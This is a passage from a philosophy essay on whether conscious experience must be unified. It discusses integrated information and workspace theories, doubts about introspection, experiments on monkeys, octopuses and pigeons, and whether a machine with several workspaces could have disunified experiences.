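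The axioms are less well supported than their name suggests. According to Phillips and Tsuchiya, Bayne objected in 2018 that they either fail to be axioms or fail to constrain a theory of consciousness. Phillips and Tsuchiya try to justify them better using category theory, a branch of mathematics for comparing mathematical structures. They argue that all the axioms follow from the idea of a universal property, a condition that picks out one thing by its relation to everything else in some domain. For instance, zero is the only natural number less than or equal to every natural number. This argument may show that the axioms have a common mathematical form, but it doesn't show that everything conscious satisfies them.

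The theory therefore needs support from experiments. Grasso and colleagues predict that changing the causal structure of part of the brain will change what a person experiences, even if her brain activity and behaviour stay much the same. Confirming this for visual space would give us some reason to trust the theory's account of space. It is harder to say what experiment could show that no experience is ever partly unified.

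### Theories that leave unity open

Global workspace theory also explains why human consciousness would be unified, but it does not require unity. On this theory, many specialised systems in the brain work separately, and information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it to all of them. If someone ignores a distant car horn while reading, the sound stays in her auditory system. If she attends to it, it enters the workspace, and she can then describe it, remember it or plan around it. A brain with one workspace can combine whatever is in it, so it is natural to expect a unified experience. But the theory does not limit every conscious system to one workspace.

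Higher-order theories also don't settle whether consciousness must be unified. Bayne and Chalmers concluded that the higher-order thought theory conflicts with the unity thesis, because a creature could have a thought about each of two states without having a single thought about both.

Bayne thinks we should not infer too much from the number of workspaces. In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, another chapter of his book, he contrasts "imperial" and "federal" models of consciousness. On an imperial model, all conscious information goes to one centre, which makes it available to the same set of systems. On a federal model, separate circuits control different kinds of behaviour. For example, pain might mainly drive an animal to avoid damage, and hunger might drive it mainly to feed. Bayne suspects that human consciousness is at least partly federal, and that working memory and inner speech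 help connect the circuits.

Bayne denies that a federal mind would have to be disunified, because a single total experience might involve several circuits. Assuming otherwise, he says, would repeat Descartes' mistake of locating the soul in the pineal gland because it was the only undivided organ in the brain. This is a fair warning against inferring the structure of experience directly from the structure of the brain. But workspace theorists have a reason to connect the two. If being conscious consists in being broadcast, the obvious account is that experiences are co-present when they are broadcast in the same workspace. Bayne has shown that separate circuits might support one experience, but he hasn't explained what would join them.

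### Can people tell that they are unified?

The leading theories disagree, but introspection might help settle the matter. Most people who consider what they are seeing, hearing and feeling find that they experience it all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists three doubts about this evidence. Two came up in the discussion of total experiences: introspection may have a bottleneck, and it may fail to detect disunity.

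The third doubt is that introspection might create the unity that people report. A hum and a twinge might be separate until someone attends to both, so attending to them can't show whether they were already together, just as a teacher can't find out whether two pupils normally sit together by calling both to her desk. Remembering how things were a moment earlier doesn't settle the matter, because remembering both might also bring them together. This doubt goes further than the other two, which don't cast doubt on the experiences people notice.

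Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, treats this as a sampling problem. People can introspect or remember only some of their experiences, and they might quickly forget disunified ones. He compares inferring from this sample that all experiences are unified to deciding that everyone is a freemason after meeting the regulars at a masonic lodge.

He also points out that people who introspect carefully have disagreed about basic matters. Some say things look flat, as if projected on a surface, while others say visual experience is richly three-dimensional. Some researchers around 1900 reported that they saw nearly everything double except what they were focusing on. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe, but most of the graduate students in his seminar came to agree with the claim after reading the literature. A defender of unity could say that the unity of experience is much more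 obvious than double vision. But Hill's failure to find a total experience suggests that unity is not obvious to everyone.

None of these doubts shows that people are disunified. I think introspection still gives people some reason to believe that the experiences they notice together were already together, since nothing seems to change when they start to pay attention.

Schwitzgebel thinks the most serious problem arises when we generalise beyond human beings. Even if every human experience were unified, we could not infer that all conscious experience is, because humans are a very narrow sample of possible minds. The inference would be like examining only birds and mammals and concluding that every animal has a backbone.

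A philosopher might avoid this problem by arguing that unity is part of the concept of consciousness. Schwitzgebel replies that people who doubt unity do not seem to misunderstand the word "consciousness" in the way that someone who denied that rectangles have four sides would misunderstand "rectangle". He suggests that we may take unity to be essential because we have considered only unified minds. Someone who had thought only about flat surfaces might likewise suppose that opposite sides of a rectangle must be parallel. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, but defenders of the conceptual claim still need to explain why people who doubt unity seem to understand the word.

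### Bayne's tests

We could also look at what a creature can do. Bayne thinks any argument against the unity thesis has to show that a subject has two experiences at the same time and that they are not co-present.

Many scientists accept only introspective reports as evidence that someone has an experience. Bayne thinks this is too strict, because it would prevent us from knowing anything about the experiences of infants or animals. In one set of experiments, researchers trained rhesus monkeys to press bars in response to different images and then showed a different image to each eye. The monkeys' responses closely matched those of people in the same situation. Bayne doubts that the monkeys were trying to report anything, but he counts their bar presses as very good evidence of what they saw, because the presses were intentional actions.

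An obvious objection is that unconscious processes guide a lot of behaviour. A woman known as D.F., whose brain was damaged by carbon monoxide, could post a letter through a slot although she could not say which way the slot was turned. Bayne answers that such processes do little on their own. D.F. could pick up a screwdriver, but she took hold of the wrong end because she did not recognise it.

He accepts that the evidence is weaker when a response is isolated from everything else a person does. In an experiment by Anthony Marcel, people with normal vision had to blink, press a button and say "yes" whenever they detected a light. They often made one response without another, such as pressing the button without saying "yes", and often failed to notice the inconsistency. If information affects only one response, we have less reason to think that the person, rather than just some mechanism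 inside her, has detected the light.

Bayne considers two principles for showing that two experiences are not co-present. Other things being equal, a subject can integrate the contents of two co-present experiences, and the same mental systems can use both. For example, a reader who sees "cob" and "web" together will normally see the word "cobweb". If she sees only two short words, this is some evidence that her experiences of them are separate.

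The evidence is only partial because other factors often affect whether experiences are integrated. Someone with no concept of an elephant can't combine the sight of a trunk and a tail into the sight of an elephant. A drowsy person may fail to integrate things she would easily integrate when alert. Two experiences may also contain too much information for one system to handle, or be suited to different uses, as when one guides reasoning and the other movement.

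The test itself can also change what someone experiences. When researchers asked one patient to mark the middle of a line with his right hand, he veered to the right, as if unaware of its left half. When he used his left hand, the problem disappeared. Bayne favors the explanation that using the left hand made the right hemisphere more active, which made the patient conscious of more of the line. Similarly, if someone reports a light when she has to speak and a sound when she has to press a button, she may never have had both experiences on the same trial, so her reports don't establish that she had both but not together.

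The two parts of the argument are also hard to establish together. A state that is cut off from most of what a creature thinks and does is less likely to be co-present with the creature's other experiences, but it is also less likely to be an experience. Bayne concludes that the unity thesis would be hard, though not impossible, to refute. This should not reassure its defenders much, because a divided mind might also pass many tests of integration.

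### Octopuses and birds

These difficulties are greater with animals that cannot describe their experiences. Schwitzgebel suggests that octopuses may be only partly unified, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also taken this possibility seriously. More than half of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues reported that an arm disconnected from the brain could still extend in the normal way when stimulated. But in 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues reported that octopuses could learn to guide an arm through a maze to food they could locate only by sight.

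A severed octopus arm can control some movements by itself, but this gives us little reason to think that the arm has experiences, because its movements are even more isolated from the rest of the animal's behaviour than the button presses in Marcel's experiment. If the arms are not conscious, an octopus might have one unified stream of consciousness and eight arms that can control some of their movements without it. The maze experiment shows that the brain can use vision to direct an arm. This counts against complete separation, but does not show that the animal experiences what it sees together with what the arm feels.

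A better test would require an octopus to combine information from two arms. For example, one arm might feel a rough or smooth surface while another feels a hard or soft one, with food available only for certain combinations. Success would be evidence of integration, although the octopus might use the two pieces of information one after the other. Failure might mean only that the task was too hard.

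An octopus might also resemble Crutchfield's imaginary person with a long, numb arm. Its arms have no fixed joints, so it cannot use joint angles to locate a touch, the way Bermúdez thinks people do. Perhaps it can feel a shell with one sucker without the shell seeming to be in any direction from what it sees. The maze experiment makes this less likely for an arm the octopus is guiding by sight, but it may be true of the other arms. If so, an octopus could have a unified consciousness without experiencing everything in one egocentric space.

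Birds and fish have no corpus callosum, though they have other connections between the two sides of the brain. Many have eyes on the sides of their heads, so each eye sees a largely different scene. Researchers have trained pigeons to tell two stimuli apart with one eye covered and then tested them with the other eye covered. In some conditions, the birds could not tell the stimuli apart with the untrained eye.

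These experiments test whether a bird can use something it learned earlier, not whether it has two experiences together at one time, so they don't establish that a pigeon has a perspective for each eye. The results also vary with conditions such as where the stimuli appear, which suggests that the two sides share only some information. And covering an eye may change which side of the brain is active, much as using a different hand changed what the patient noticed. A more informative experiment would be to show each eye something different at the same time and reward the bird for responding to the combination.

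### Machines with several workspaces

Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question from whether its experiences, if it had any, would be co-present. Experts disagree widely about the first question. Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Some prominent philosophers and scientists think it is very distant or impossible. We can discuss the second question without answering the first, just as we can ask whether Borgy's experiences would be co-present without believing that he could exist.

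We can easily confuse the question of whether a system is conscious with the question of whether its experiences share one perspective. Prentner (2026), in *Categorical AI phenomenology*, treats the question of whether computers could be conscious as the question of whether they could have their own subjective perspective on the world. If we also assume that a perspective must be unified, we have answered the second question without an argument. Prentner hopes to reconstruct unity and other familiar features from a set of possible experiences and the relations between them, rather than assuming unity at the start. But in his simplest models, the relation is that one experience can follow another, and this alone would not make two simultaneous experiences co-present.

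Schwitzgebel gives a direct argument about unity in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that workspace theory is correct, so that information is conscious when it is available to a wide range of other processes.
2. Human consciousness is unified because the human brain has one workspace.
3. Engineers need not give a machine only one. A robot might send information about walking to one area and information about speech to another, with few connections between them.
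4. If the areas were completely disconnected, the robot might have two separate centres of experience.
5. If they were partly connected, its experiences might be only partly unified.
6. So we should not expect unity to be a general feature of conscious machines.

He adds that information might be available to some processes and not others, so it could be indeterminate whether the robot was conscious of something. He thinks most other theories of consciousness, including higher-order and biological theories, allow disunity at least as easily. Integrated information theory is an exception, but he thinks its sharp boundaries have implausible consequences.

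Bayne's earlier discussion of federal minds suggests a reply. Steps 4 and 5 assume that experiences are co-present only if the same processes can use them. If one total experience can involve several circuits, then a robot with two workspaces might still have a unified consciousness. Schwitzgebel can answer that he is assuming workspace theory, on which it is natural to explain co-presence by a shared workspace. This seems reasonable, since Bayne does not explain what would unify the circuits. But the argument is then only as strong as workspace theory and the account of co-presence that we add to it.

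A defender of integrated information theory would reject step 1. On that theory, consciousness depends on the causal structure of the machine's physical parts, so two computers running the same program could differ in whether they were conscious and in how many experiences they had. We therefore could not work out how many perspectives there were by counting the workspaces in the program. Under the theory, the robot could have two separate experiences, but not two that overlapped.

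Someone could also accept that the robot has two separate centres of experience but deny that it is a counterexample to the unity thesis, because it might be two subjects in one body. Bayne avoids this problem for people by counting organisms as subjects, but a robot is not an organism. We could instead count its bodies, programs or workspaces, and the unity thesis might be true on one count and false on another. If we counted one subject for each perspective, the thesis would be almost empty, as Masrour warned. His own claim avoids this problem, because we can ask whether a machine has any lonely experiences without deciding how many subjects it contains.

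A machine's organisation would be easier to study than an octopus's. Engineers could record which processes used which information, cut or add connections, and repeat the same test many times. They could probably establish exactly how much access unity the machine had. But they would still need a theory to determine whether its experiences were co-present, and Bayne's principles are less useful here than with animals. He takes intentional action as evidence of consciousness partly because the two occur together in human beings, and we do not know whether they would in a machine.

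Asking the machine would not settle the question either. Prentner notes that large language models, like people, often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own reasoning. A model that learned from human writing might describe its experience as unified because people describe theirs that way. Its statement would therefore be weak evidence that it was conscious or that it had a single perspective.

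A robot that perceived through cameras in several cities might, like Borgy, have several points of view and no single centre. A system that dealt only with text might not represent anything as being around it. If the S-thesis were true, any two experiences such a system had that presented nothing in space could not be co-present, however closely the system integrated them. Revonsuo would be inclined to say that it contained more than one subject. But it seems strange to count a text system's subjects by whether it experiences space, when it might have no use for space.

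Schwitzgebel also suggests that thinking about machines should make us less sure that our own experience is unified. If unity depends on architecture, human experience may be less unified than people suppose, and introspection and memory may hide this. That is possible, but the argument about machines does not make it likely, because he bases it on workspace theory, which is also the theory that best explains why human experience would be unified.

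### Who has to make the case

Schwitzgebel thinks the burden of proof is on those who say unity is essential to consciousness, not on those who doubt it. This seems right for claims about every possible conscious system. Masrour makes such a claim, so he needs more than the observation that he has never found a lonely experience. Defenders of integrated information theory need evidence that does not assume the theory's axioms. Defenders of the egocentric S-thesis have to explain away both Borgy and human thoughts that do not seem to be located anywhere.

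The burden of proof is different for Bayne's claim about human beings. Introspection gives it some initial support, so a critic should produce a human case and show both that the person had two experiences and that the experiences were not co-present. Someone who says that octopuses or robots *are* disunified must first show that they are conscious, then meet the same standard. The claim that they *might* be disunified is much easier to defend, because it requires only a coherent description of such a mind and a credible theory that allows it.

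Workspace and higher-order theorists can supply the theory, but most of their work concerns what makes a single state conscious. If two contents are each available to many processes, but only some of those processes can use both, these theorists still have to say whether the two are experienced together. Until they do, we could know exactly how a robot's workspaces overlapped without knowing how many perspectives it had.
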